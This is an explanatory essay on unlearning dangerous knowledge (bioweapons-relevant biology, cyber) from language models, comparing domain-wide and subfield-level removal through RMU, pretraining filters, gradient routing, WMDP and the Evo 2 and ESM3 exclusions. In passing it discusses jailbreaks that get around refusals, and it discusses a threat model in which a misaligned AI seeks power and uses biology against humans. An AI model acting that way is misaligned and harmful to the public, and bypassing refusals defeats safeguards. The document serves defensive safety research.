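# Choosing the level of a concept hierarchy at which to remove dangerous knowledge from language models

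## What unlearning removes and what the levels are

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove targeted knowledge while leaving its other abilities unchanged. Large language models need it because they are trained on enormous amounts of text, mostly collected from the web, that nobody reads in full beforehand. Along with grammar and history, they pick up material their developers would rather exclude, such as private details about individuals, passages from copyrighted books, and technical knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon.

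A developer removing dangerous knowledge from a language model has to choose which level of a concept hierarchy to target. The levels range from a whole domain, such as virology, through a subfield, such as the part of virology that worries biosecurity experts, to a list of specific facts. A broad target also removes knowledge that is useful to students and doctors, while a narrow one may leave enough for someone to work out the missing part.

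### Why remove knowledge when a model can refuse

The usual safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals so that it learns to decline. The knowledge stays in the model, so anyone who gets around the refusal can get the answer, and people do this with *jailbreaks* (prompts written to bypass the safety training). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) made this a central argument for removal in *The WMDP Benchmark*, since a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks.

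That argument was mainly about closed models, where a company keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on its own servers and can also screen requests and answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so people can run the model without that screening. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone who downloads an open model can modify it, and that the developer cannot recall the copies. The case for removing dangerous knowledge is therefore strongest for open-weight models, where the removal also has to withstand the most modification.

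Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, attribute the weakness of refusals to how models are trained. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, produces capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training mostly brings out capabilities the model already has.

All of this assumes that the knowledge is gone. A method that leaves it in the weights and only makes it harder to reach has the same weakness as a refusal. Removal also denies the knowledge to vaccine researchers, not just attackers. As a partial solution for closed models, Li and colleagues suggested serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users.

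### What counts as removed

The word "unlearning" originally had a stricter meaning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, and researchers asked how to delete one person's records from a model already trained on them. The ideal result is the model the developer would have got by training from scratch on the training data $D$ without those records $F$. Because training is partly random, exact unlearning has to match the probability distribution of such retrained models. Approximate unlearning has to come within some stated distance of that distribution.

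Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "unlearning" for making a model behave as if it had never trained on particular data. They argue that most work on dangerous knowledge instead stops a model from showing certain knowledge, and that which knowledge this covers depends on someone's policy. For example, a request to "forget Stephen King" could cover biographical facts, the novels, quotations, or discussion of the film adaptations, and the request doesn't specify which. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, make the same distinction between asking a model to produce nothing related to X and asking it to behave as if it had never trained on X.

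Dangerous knowledge falls under the first kind, and not only by convention. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *observed information*, which appears in the training text, from *latent information*, which a model can derive from patterns in that text. Suppose one document mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, even though no document says so. *Higher-order concepts* are a level above both kinds of information and are vaguer still.

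Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show why removing a concept is difficult. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of the character and retrain the model, but photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes would remain. The developer could instead delete everything about comic books, spiders, and the colors red and blue. The first deletion is too small and the second is far too large, which is the same problem as choosing a level in a concept hierarchy.

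There is also the matter of how thoroughly the knowledge has gone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sorts results into three grades:

- **Behavioral suppression:** the model no longer gives the answer under ordinary prompting, though the knowledge may persist in the weights.
- **Representation-level attenuation:** the knowledge is weaker inside the model but still partly there.
- **True forgetting:** the model behaves like one that never trained on the forget set. For large language models this remains an open challenge.

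I.e., the level of a target and the depth of its removal are separate questions. A developer can suppress a whole domain shallowly.

### The forget set, the retain set and the objective

Most methods for finished models need two collections of text. The *forget set* represents what should go, and the *retain set* represents what should stay. The developer then trains the model further to minimize a weighted sum of two losses, a loss being a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behavior. Rezaei and colleagues give the common form, which amounts to

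$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily retention counts against forgetting. Methods differ mainly in what they choose for $\ell_{\text{forget}}$.

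Nothing in the formula marks where the target ends, so the examples have to set the boundary. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set defines the *effective* forget set. They removed knowledge of the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster from a small Llama model, using an existing dataset in which the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set. No retained example therefore protected unrelated abilities involving the word, such as spelling it. They then asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger". The original model answered correctly, but after unlearning with five of the six methods, it gave wrong answers or gibberish.

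### Three ways to intervene

**Unlearning a finished model.** The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text in the forget set less probable. In the formula above, $\ell_{\text{forget}}$ is then the usual prediction loss with a minus sign. Gradient ascent easily damages the model's general ability to write, which is one reason for adding the retain term.

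Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, works inside the model instead of on its output. As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are the layer's *activations*, and later layers build on them. RMU proceeds as follows:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and pick one fairly early layer.
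2. Draw a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ once and hold it fixed.
3. On forget text, push the layer's activations toward $c \cdot \mathbf{u}$, where $c$ is a scaling number.
4. On retain text, pull the activations back toward those of the frozen copy.

Writing $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ for the activations of the two models on token $t$, the losses are averages over tokens of

$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{retain}} = \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2$$

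The later layers then receive a large, meaningless signal whenever the text resembles the forget set. Li and colleagues needed to update only three layers. On Zephyr-7B, an open model, accuracy on their hazardous-biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%.

They had collected harmless biology papers for the retain set, but RMU worked better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text, so they used Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. This matters for the question of levels because it gave RMU few examples of the biology it was supposed to leave alone.

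**Filtering the training data.** A developer can also leave the targeted text out of pretraining, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology relevant to weapons, training models with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch. A keyword search first flagged suspicious documents. In one version, a classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents, while a stricter version removed every flagged document. The stricter filter discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the models showed no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training did. However, it can't remove knowledge from a model that already exists, and it requires labeling hundreds of millions of documents without too many mistakes.

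A newer approach lets the model learn the target knowledge but confines it to a part of the network that the developer can later switch off. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the general technique. During training, each example produces a gradient, the set of corrections to apply to the weights. Gradient routing masks some of those corrections, depending on the example, to control which data changes which part of the network.

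Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version with simple rules. Text labeled as target text updates only a reserved set of weights. Some of the text labeled harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them. All other text, including text that could not be labeled with confidence, trains the model normally. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

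The method is attractive because it tolerates labeling errors. Unlabeled Spanish text still mostly updated the reserved weights, presumably because those weights already handled Spanish. However, the models were tiny by current standards, with at most 254 million parameters.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, or *experts*. The method moves hazardous knowledge that the model has already learned into a designated group of experts. Training on hazardous text updates only this group, training on general text updates only the original experts, and the parts of the model that all tokens share stay frozen. The designated group is switched off while the original experts train on general text, and the hazardous knowledge left in the original experts decays.

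### A harmless hierarchy

Harry Potter is convenient for illustrating the levels because it is harmless fiction and a standard test case in unlearning research.

| Concept | Rough level | A sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Domain | History writing |
| The Harry Potter books | Subfield | *The Lord of the Rings* |
| Ron Weasley, a character | Between subfield and fact | Hermione Granger |
| "Ron is 16 years old" | Fact | "Ron has red hair" |

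Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books. Fiction is the *parent* concept, *The Lord of the Rings* is a *sibling* under the same parent, and Ron Weasley is a *child*. Removing the target should also remove its children, but leave its siblings and most of the parent intact. Siblings that the developer wants to keep are *benign neighbors*, and damage to them is *collateral damage*. If the target is only Ron's age, Ron becomes the parent and his hair color becomes a benign neighbor.

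Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, turned two of these levels into formal definitions. For *domain-level* forgetting, they assume a function $\phi$ that assigns each text to a domain. A request names a domain $q_{\text{dom}}$, such as Harry Potter, and the *real* forget set contains every training text that falls under it:

$$D_f^{\text{real}} = \{\, x \in D \mid \phi(x) = q_{\text{dom}} \,\}$$

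This is not enough, because a model that has lost the exact sentences may still answer a reworded question. So they define an *ideal* forget set, which adds texts from outside the training data that carry the same information:

$$D_f^{\text{ideal}} = D_f^{\text{real}} \cup \{\, x' \notin D \mid \exists x \in D_f^{\text{real}},\; x' \sim x \,\}$$

The symbol $\sim$ means semantic equivalence. Xu and colleagues give paraphrases and logical entailments as examples. In *instance-level* forgetting, the request is a specific statement $q_{\text{inst}}$, such as "Ron is 16 years old". The real forget set is $\{x \in D \mid x = q_{\text{inst}}\}$, and the ideal set again adds the semantic equivalents of $q_{\text{inst}}$.

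These definitions are useful, but applying them requires hard decisions about $\phi$ and $\sim$. To compute $\phi$, someone must already have decided what counts as part of Harry Potter, including whether an interview about the film sets counts. And if $\sim$ includes entailments, even a single fact has no clear boundary. Ron's age follows from his birthday and the date of the scene, so thoroughly removing his age also means dealing with his birthday.

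A smaller oddity is that the instance-level definition, read literally, leaves a paraphrase that occurs in the training data $D$ out of both sets. The real set requires an exact match, and the added texts must come from outside $D$. This is probably a slip, because the forget set that Xu and colleagues construct in practice includes paraphrases whether or not they occur in $D$. They build it by having the target model write text about the domain, or reword the statement, until new samples add little variety.

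In this scheme, Harry Potter and biosecurity are both "domains", so it does not separate a broad field from a hazardous part of it. That distinction is the most disputed one for dangerous knowledge, so three levels serve better than two. A later survey by the same group, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), instead lists four levels: instance, entity, concept and domain. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses only samples and entities. It reports that developers usually turn a request to remove an entity into a request to remove samples, by writing a set of texts about the entity.

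That conversion can change the level without anyone noticing. According to *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), earlier research found that many methods aimed at an entity still work at the instance level, removing the listed examples but leaving other knowledge of the entity in the model.

### The request, the unit of data and the test

"Level" means different things in "domain-level unlearning" and "token-level filtering." The first term describes the *level of the request*, which is how broad the target is. The second describes the *unit of data*, which is the size of the pieces that the developer deletes or trains against. A third term, the *level of the test*, describes what the evaluation's questions cover.

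In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the request stayed the same while the unit of filtering changed. They wanted to remove medicine, a domain, and keep biology. They filtered the training data in two ways, by dropping whole documents and by dropping individual tokens inside documents. Token filtering did less harm to biology for the same loss of medical knowledge, but it did not make the target narrower, because deleting every medical token is still an attempt to remove all of medicine.

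| Work | Request | Unit of data | Test of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Papers and passages of text | Multiple-choice questions |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Documents or tokens | Prediction of medical text, exam questions, consumer health questions |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Wikipedia articles | Prediction of biology text |
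| Peleg and colleagues | 25 facts about one event | Question-and-answer pairs | Direct, reverse and indirect questions |

Even the position of a subject in the hierarchy varies between these works. Rathi and Radford count virology questions as part of the medical knowledge to be removed, while Li and colleagues treat virology as a neighbor of biosecurity that should be kept. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two filters for the same biology target. One dropped only biology articles, and the stricter one in effect removed biology's siblings too, by also dropping articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

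The type of question alone can change whether unlearning appears to have worked. Peleg and colleagues wrote 25 facts about the *Challenger* disaster and asked about each in several ways. A direct question names the event and asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks for the shuttle. An indirect question refers only to the disaster of January 1986, without naming the event. They counted a fact as forgotten only if none of its questions recovered it. With RMU trained on the older dataset, direct questions still recovered 4% of the facts. The share rose to 80% when indirect questions counted too, and to 100% under reverse questions.

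Peleg and colleagues arranged the neighboring knowledge to be retained in 16 tiers of decreasing closeness to the target. The nearest tier covers other facts about the shuttle *Challenger*, such as the year of its first flight. The next tiers cover subjects such as the shuttle *Columbia* and its disaster, and more distant tiers cover other accidents and space missions. A test that samples only the distant tiers can miss damage to knowledge close to the target.

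### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the evidence about dangerous knowledge comes from a single test. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released together with RMU, contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Experts wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions divide as follows:

| Part | Questions |
|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 |
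| Chemistry | 408 |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 |
| Total | 3,668 |

The biology part has six categories: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics and easy editing, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vector research, and expanding access. "Dual-use" describes knowledge that serves both harmful and beneficial purposes.

The name includes "proxy" because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous. The experts instead wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it, and they removed anything sensitive. Li and colleagues describe three zones of knowledge. General biology is green and should be kept, expert-level virology is yellow and should be tested and removed, and instructions for a weapon are red. They hope that removing the yellow knowledge also removes the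 red.

While writing the benchmark, they set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU, which supports the link between yellow and especially sensitive knowledge for one model and one method.

The zones also amount to a choice of level. The biology part of WMDP targets a hazardous subfield, and developers should preserve general biology knowledge. (Li and colleagues ran RMU on the biology and cybersecurity targets but not on chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit outweighed the drawbacks.) But the score comes from a finite list of questions about particular facts, in a format with known weaknesses. A score near 25% shows that a model can't reliably pick the right answers to the 1,273 biology questions, but concluding that it no longer knows the subfield requires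 a further inference.

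## The case for removing a whole domain

The first argument for removing a whole domain is that it is hard to say in advance which parts of a subject are dangerous. If a developer removes all of virology, nobody has to judge whether each paper on viruses is safe. Removing the whole field also leaves the model with less related knowledge from which it could reconstruct something the developer failed to list.

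The AI safety researchers Fabien Roger and Stephen Casper have set out much of the reasoning for removing a whole domain. Roger worries mainly about knowledge that an AI system could itself use against people, and Casper about capabilities that nobody thought to test for.

### Knowledge that is hard to rediscover

Fabien Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, asks what developers should remove from a model if they had a method that worked. He sorts knowledge by how hard it would be for the model to rediscover, and lists two kinds that are "very hard to rediscover from scratch". The first is "Biology, and in particular virology", and the second is most facts about the AI's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory that built it.

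Roger doesn't explain why biology is on the list, but it is probably there because so much of biology comes from observation. A model usually can't work out how a particular protein behaves just by thinking, the way it can derive a theorem, because somebody has to measure it. But Roger expects that an AI with enough time to think could probably rediscover persuasion strategies or common types of software vulnerability. He would remove those too, but he counts on developers to do at least basic monitoring of the AI's written reasoning. He thinks removing biology would probably help even if the AI is very good at reasoning in ways people can't read.

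Most work on dangerous knowledge focuses on human attackers. Roger includes them, but he is mainly concerned with a *misaligned* AI (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) trying to take power. Refusal training offers little protection in this case, since the AI itself would be the attacker. Lack of knowledge would still hinder it: "Threatening humans with bioweapons is hard when you don't know anything about biology".

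Roger also acknowledges that removal can't prevent a model from applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose, rediscovering the missing information, or reading it in a document that a user supplies. He expects the last two problems to grow as AI improves, and he doesn't expect removal to hold back a radically superintelligent system. Models reason much better now than they did in 2024, so they can probably rediscover more of the missing information, though the gain may be smaller in subjects that depend on laboratory measurements.

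The argument also depends on having a removal method that works, and none of the techniques that Roger and Aghyad Deeb tested in 2024 came close to working.

### Models that know only what their task needs

Casper, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, argued more generally in 2023 that an AI system in a high-stakes setting should know only what its application requires. He calls this *scoping*. It still allows for broad systems, because many applications need a wide range of abilities, though hardly any need all of them.

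One argument for removing a whole domain is that developers can't anticipate every way a model might fail. They can test for the dangers they have thought of, but a model that lacks abilities outside its purpose is also safer against some of the dangers they haven't. Limiting a model in this way, called scoping, requires developers to justify keeping a subject rather than justify removing each dangerous fact.

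Casper distinguishes two ways of getting there:

- **Passive forgetting** works like a whitelist. The developer decides what the model should be able to do and lets the rest go, for example by training only on carefully chosen text, or by compressing a model so that it keeps its performance on the chosen tasks alone.
- **Active unlearning** works like a blacklist. The developer names what should go and then trains or edits the model against it. RMU is an active method.

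Passive forgetting is the widest removal because it takes out even domains that nobody named. Unfortunately, it is hard to achieve in large language models. Casper cites evidence that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples) leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining intact. A developer who wants a whitelist is therefore better off applying it before pretraining. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is a hybrid because the model never learns the material, but the developers still had to name it.

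Casper's argument supports removing a whole domain mainly when the model has a defined job that doesn't involve it. His examples of what to leave out of high-stakes systems include whole fields, such as biotechnology, virology and nuclear physics. But he wants to remove less from a general assistant. He says a model scoped to be useless for bioterrorism should still be a helpful general assistant and pass the AP Biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit.

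### What a wide boundary gains

One benefit of removing a whole domain is a safety margin. A model can derive new information from separate harmless statements, which Bogen and colleagues call latent information. This is a problem for any short list of targets because those statements stay in the model. Removing the whole domain also removes many of them.

A comment under Roger's post illustrates the worry with Harry Potter. Suppose we could remove everything about Harry Potter from a model and nothing else. The commenter wouldn't be surprised if this left a hole of exactly the right shape, so that the model recovered the rest after a little training on Harry Potter text. If we had removed all fantasy fiction, the remaining knowledge would presumably reveal much less about what was missing. This is only a thought experiment, and it assumes that recovery is easy because of the surrounding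 knowledge.

A domain also includes the knowledge behind skills. Roger points out that most skills require knowledge that a developer could in principle remove, as writing Python requires knowing its syntax. A list of facts can easily omit such knowledge because people don't usually think of it as a fact.

Documents are also often easier to label when the boundary is broad. A person needs much less expertise to tell that a document is about virology than to tell whether it would help somebody do harm. With a broad boundary, the developer doesn't have to list exactly which statements are dangerous. Such a list would itself be hazardous, and WMDP uses proxy questions for the same reason.

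Roger adds that developers have to get a pretraining filter right on the first try, because experiments on smaller models only partly predict what a large model will learn or guess. That seems to me a reason to err toward removing too much. But he also warns that a filter strict enough to stop a large model from guessing the missing facts may harm its performance on related tasks.

Labeling a domain isn't trivial either, since researchers already disagree about where virology belongs. A wide boundary still leaves some documents hard to classify, but a mistake on one of them is more likely to involve harmless material than a mistake at a narrow boundary.

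Finally, many deployments never need the domain. Users of a model that reviews code or handles train bookings don't need it to know any virology. This argument is strong for a company that builds a model for one purpose, or that runs many copies of an AI internally as programmers. It is weaker for a general chatbot, since people often ask chatbots about their health, and weaker still for an open-weight model, whose developer doesn't know what people will use it for.

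### A second model for vetted users

If some users do need the domain, the developer can keep two models. Li and colleagues suggested this for their unlearned model, and Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* contains a more detailed plan from January 2024. (Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted.) The plan has three steps:

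1. Remove biology data from the training text, "particularly synth bio and virology", and check that the resulting model is weak at biology. If nobody needs a model that can answer biology questions, the developer can stop here.
2. Otherwise, take the same base model and fine-tune a copy on the biology data that was left out.
3. Offer that copy through a separate access point with its own countermeasures, including identity checks and human monitoring.

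The plan assumes that a serious attempt at misuse would take at least hundreds of queries, and possibly thousands, so monitors would have many chances to catch it. Separating the biology model also makes monitoring cheaper, because only a small fraction of users would need it. Checking every conversation with a popular chatbot by hand would be enormously expensive.

Roger similarly suggests making variants of a model that know or lack particular sets of information. If data filtering is used to make them, he suggests training a minimal base model without specialized knowledge and then adding the key domains each variant needs. For example, a variant working on cybersecurity would know about vulnerabilities.

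Confining a domain to a removable part of the network, as Shilov and colleagues did, could make it simpler to provide models with and without that domain. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) say this training has an advantage over filtering because it can produce both versions, with the full one going only to trusted users.

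All of these plans require the developer to keep control of the full model. An open-weight developer can publish the reduced model and host the full one for vetted users, but can't vet who uses the full model once its weights are published.

### Two developers that left out viruses

Developers of biological models have already removed whole domains. These models resemble language models but learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. The two best-known cases are Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose weights are public.

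Evo 2 is a DNA model that the nonprofit Arc Institute and its collaborators released in February 2025. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, from its training data. They did this to ensure that the open model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". Evo 1 had the same exclusion. After its release, experts raised concerns about misuse, and the team worked with them on the precautions for Evo 2. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) also attributes the decision to potential ethics and safety risks.

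The stated danger was human viruses, but the team also left out similar viruses that infect other animals, plants and fungi (The New York Times, 2026). This wider exclusion is an example of the safety margin. It still didn't cover all of virology, because the training data included bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. One of the developers told Stanford University (2025) that they had left out the genomes of viruses, which is a little too broad. In the terms used here, the target lies between a domain and a hazardous subfield.

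The exclusion had the intended effect on the released model. Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 predicted the excluded kinds of genome poorly, and that its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. When they tried to make it generate human viral proteins, the results were effectively random. They also warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

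EvolutionaryScale removed data related to viruses from ESM3-open, its protein model with 1.4 billion parameters, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In the model card, the company described this as a safety precaution, meant to make the model as weak as possible on worrying sequences while preserving its performance elsewhere. It also removed about 14% of the keywords users could use to describe the protein they wanted.

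EvolutionaryScale then compared ESM3-open with a model of the same size trained without the filter. One test measured how well the models' predictions of mutation effects correlated with laboratory results. Another scored their predictions of protein structure on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Without the filter | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations, other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
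| Structure of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The first two rows are close to what advocates of wide removal hope for. ESM3-open did no better on viral proteins than a simple baseline with no knowledge of the protein family, and it lost almost nothing on other proteins. The last row is less encouraging. The model could still predict the structures of viral proteins nearly as well, presumably because all proteins fold according to the same physics.

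The company kept viral data in its larger ESM3 models, and Biohub's *ESM3* offers the model through a hosted service as well as the open download. This resembles the two-model plan, although a hosted service doesn't necessarily vet its users.

The ESM developers didn't make the exclusion permanent. By 2026 Biohub, the research organization that now publishes the ESM models, had released the weights of a later model whose training data included viral proteins. According to *ESMC 6B*, Biohub decided to release the model openly after assessing the risks. Its hosted platform restricts requests involving controlled pathogens and toxins, but those restrictions don't apply to anyone who downloads the weights.

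These cases are weaker evidence for language models than they may seem. Sequence databases generally record which organism a sequence came from, so the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open had labels to start from. Text about viruses is mixed in with text about medicine, history and the news, and has no such labels.

### The cost to medicine

The main objection is that people also use virology to fight viruses. Biohub lists several medical uses of earlier ESM models. BioNTech and InstaDeep, for example, fine-tuned one on the spike proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Other researchers used an ESM model to help design potent antibodies against the same virus. Removing virology would also affect work beyond infectious disease. One scientist told The New York Times that "a lot of our science rests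 on viruses as technology," and doctors use modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells.

The loss is even broader for a general assistant, because removing medicine removes the answers to ordinary health questions, even if token filtering preserves more of biology.

Advocates reply that people with a legitimate use for the knowledge should still have access to it. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes a framework, endorsed by more than 100 researchers, for governing certain biological data the way institutions handle sensitive health records. Jaspreet Pannu, a biosecurity researcher and co-author of the Evo 2 paper, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access. This reply answers the vaccine objection well when someone can control access. But the framework covers only certain datasets, so its supporters don't necessarily favor removing a whole domain.

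The reply is less convincing for open models. BioNTech and InstaDeep's work suggests that a vaccine researcher could take a model without viral data and train it on the viruses they need. Anyone else with the data and some expertise could do the same. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their own filtered models with few resources. Removing a domain therefore gives less protection when legitimate researchers can easily put it back.

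Vetting users is difficult even for a closed model. When a commenter under Roger's post suggested treating misuse as an authentication problem, the reply was that a company can almost never tell from an account whether its owner is a student or a professional hacker. A hospital or a vaccine manufacturer can prove what it does, but a student usually can't and would probably be left with the model that lacks virology knowledge.

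## The case for removing only the hazardous subfield

Removing only the hazardous subfield is a middle position that would still let students learn most of virology from the model. Most published work on removing dangerous knowledge aims at this level, and much of it used the WMDP benchmark to decide what to remove.

### How the WMDP authors drew the line

Li and colleagues started from threat models, accounts of the steps an attacker would have to take. Experts then wrote questions about knowledge that would help with those steps, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each question. In biology they focused on agents that could spread and cause a pandemic, because they expected most of the new risk to come from those.

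Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from the papers that experts had drawn on to write the questions. For the retain set, they sampled papers from across general biology, leaving out the forget papers and using keywords to exclude the topics of the questions. So in practice, the experts' choice of sources defined the hazardous subfield.

They mostly chose offensive knowledge, because removing defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, could hinder beneficial uses. But they also included research on viral vectors, the modified viruses used in gene therapy. They acknowledged its significant medical benefits but reasoned that wide public access to it would probably add little value and could do harm. That is partly a judgment about who needs the knowledge, and a company developing gene therapies might well disagree.

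For cybersecurity, a language model rated passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, from 0 to 10 for offensive technical detail. Only passages that scored at least 9 went into the forget set. A textbook passage about hacking would qualify only if it contained enough detail to carry out an attack. The biology boundary depends on topic rather than practical detail, so it could include a history of a hazardous topic that the cybersecurity boundary would exclude.

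### Why they did not unlearn chemistry

Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning because they weren't sure that removing it justified the harm to a model's general abilities. They don't elaborate, but a possible reason is that the largest category of chemistry questions in WMDP, with 127 of the 408, covers general knowledge about materials and their properties, which would be hard to remove without also removing a good deal of ordinary chemistry. The biology part of WMDP has no such category. The cybersecurity part has one for background knowledge, but it accounts for only 271 of 1,987 questions.

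RMU removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge but not chemistry, so the chemistry scores give a rough check on how far the removal spread. Zephyr-7B scored 45.8% on the chemistry questions both before and after. Two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, lost 3.2 and 0.5 percentage points. The removal did little damage to chemistry knowledge, but it did damage introductory virology, which is much closer to the target.

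### Later work with the same target

Later researchers changed the method more than the target. O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining data instead of applying unlearning to a finished model, but they generated their keyword list from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set and measured success with the biology part of WMDP. If the WMDP experts drew the boundary in the wrong place, a filter built this way will probably repeat the mistake, and the benchmark won't reveal it.

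Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their target was wider in one respect, since it covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but they still did not target general chemistry or biology.

They needed a classifier to score every document for harmfulness but had no labeled documents to test one on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. Its answers to WMDP questions served as harmful documents, and its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU served as harmless ones.

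Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier. The best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to flag violations of written rules about harmful content, had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labeled examples, scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over the entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so they scanned it with the smaller model.

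They then trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair learned from unfiltered data and the other from filtered data, with the same number of examples. At the threshold they selected, filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Guessing gives 25%, so the share of above-chance accuracy that survived was

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.67$$

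Chen and colleagues report a 33% relative reduction. They found no significant drop on any of the harmless tests, which covered prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions.

The result is better evidence that a filter can spare the neighboring science than that it can remove the subfield. Accuracy on the subfield was only 8.7 points above chance without the filter, and two thirds of that margin remained with it. From such a low baseline, we can't infer much about what the same filter would do to a model that knows the subject well. Chen and colleagues could have set a stricter threshold, but they observed that overly aggressive filters mainly harmed chemistry and biology, the subjects they were trying to keep.

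Their filtering failed when they added the Sonnet classifier as a second step. The filtered model did slightly better on WMDP than the unfiltered one, even though that classifier had won the earlier comparison. They suggest this happened because real documents differ from the synthetic ones and because harm is too nuanced to specify easily in a prompt. They also read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched the target, but this can't show how much harmful text the filters missed.

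Kyle O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the result because both teams had reached the same broad conclusion with different methods. But O'Brien also found these positive results hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative ones (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*).

### What companies disclose about their filters

Companies have published much less about the filters behind the models they release. OpenAI reports in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. This wording suggests that OpenAI targeted a hazardous subfield, but doesn't specify where that subfield begins and ends.

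*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half for the gpt-oss models. Halving a dataset needn't remove any topic completely, but it reduces how much the model trains on the whole area. OpenAI seems to have combined a filter for the hazardous part with a milder reduction across a wider part of biology.

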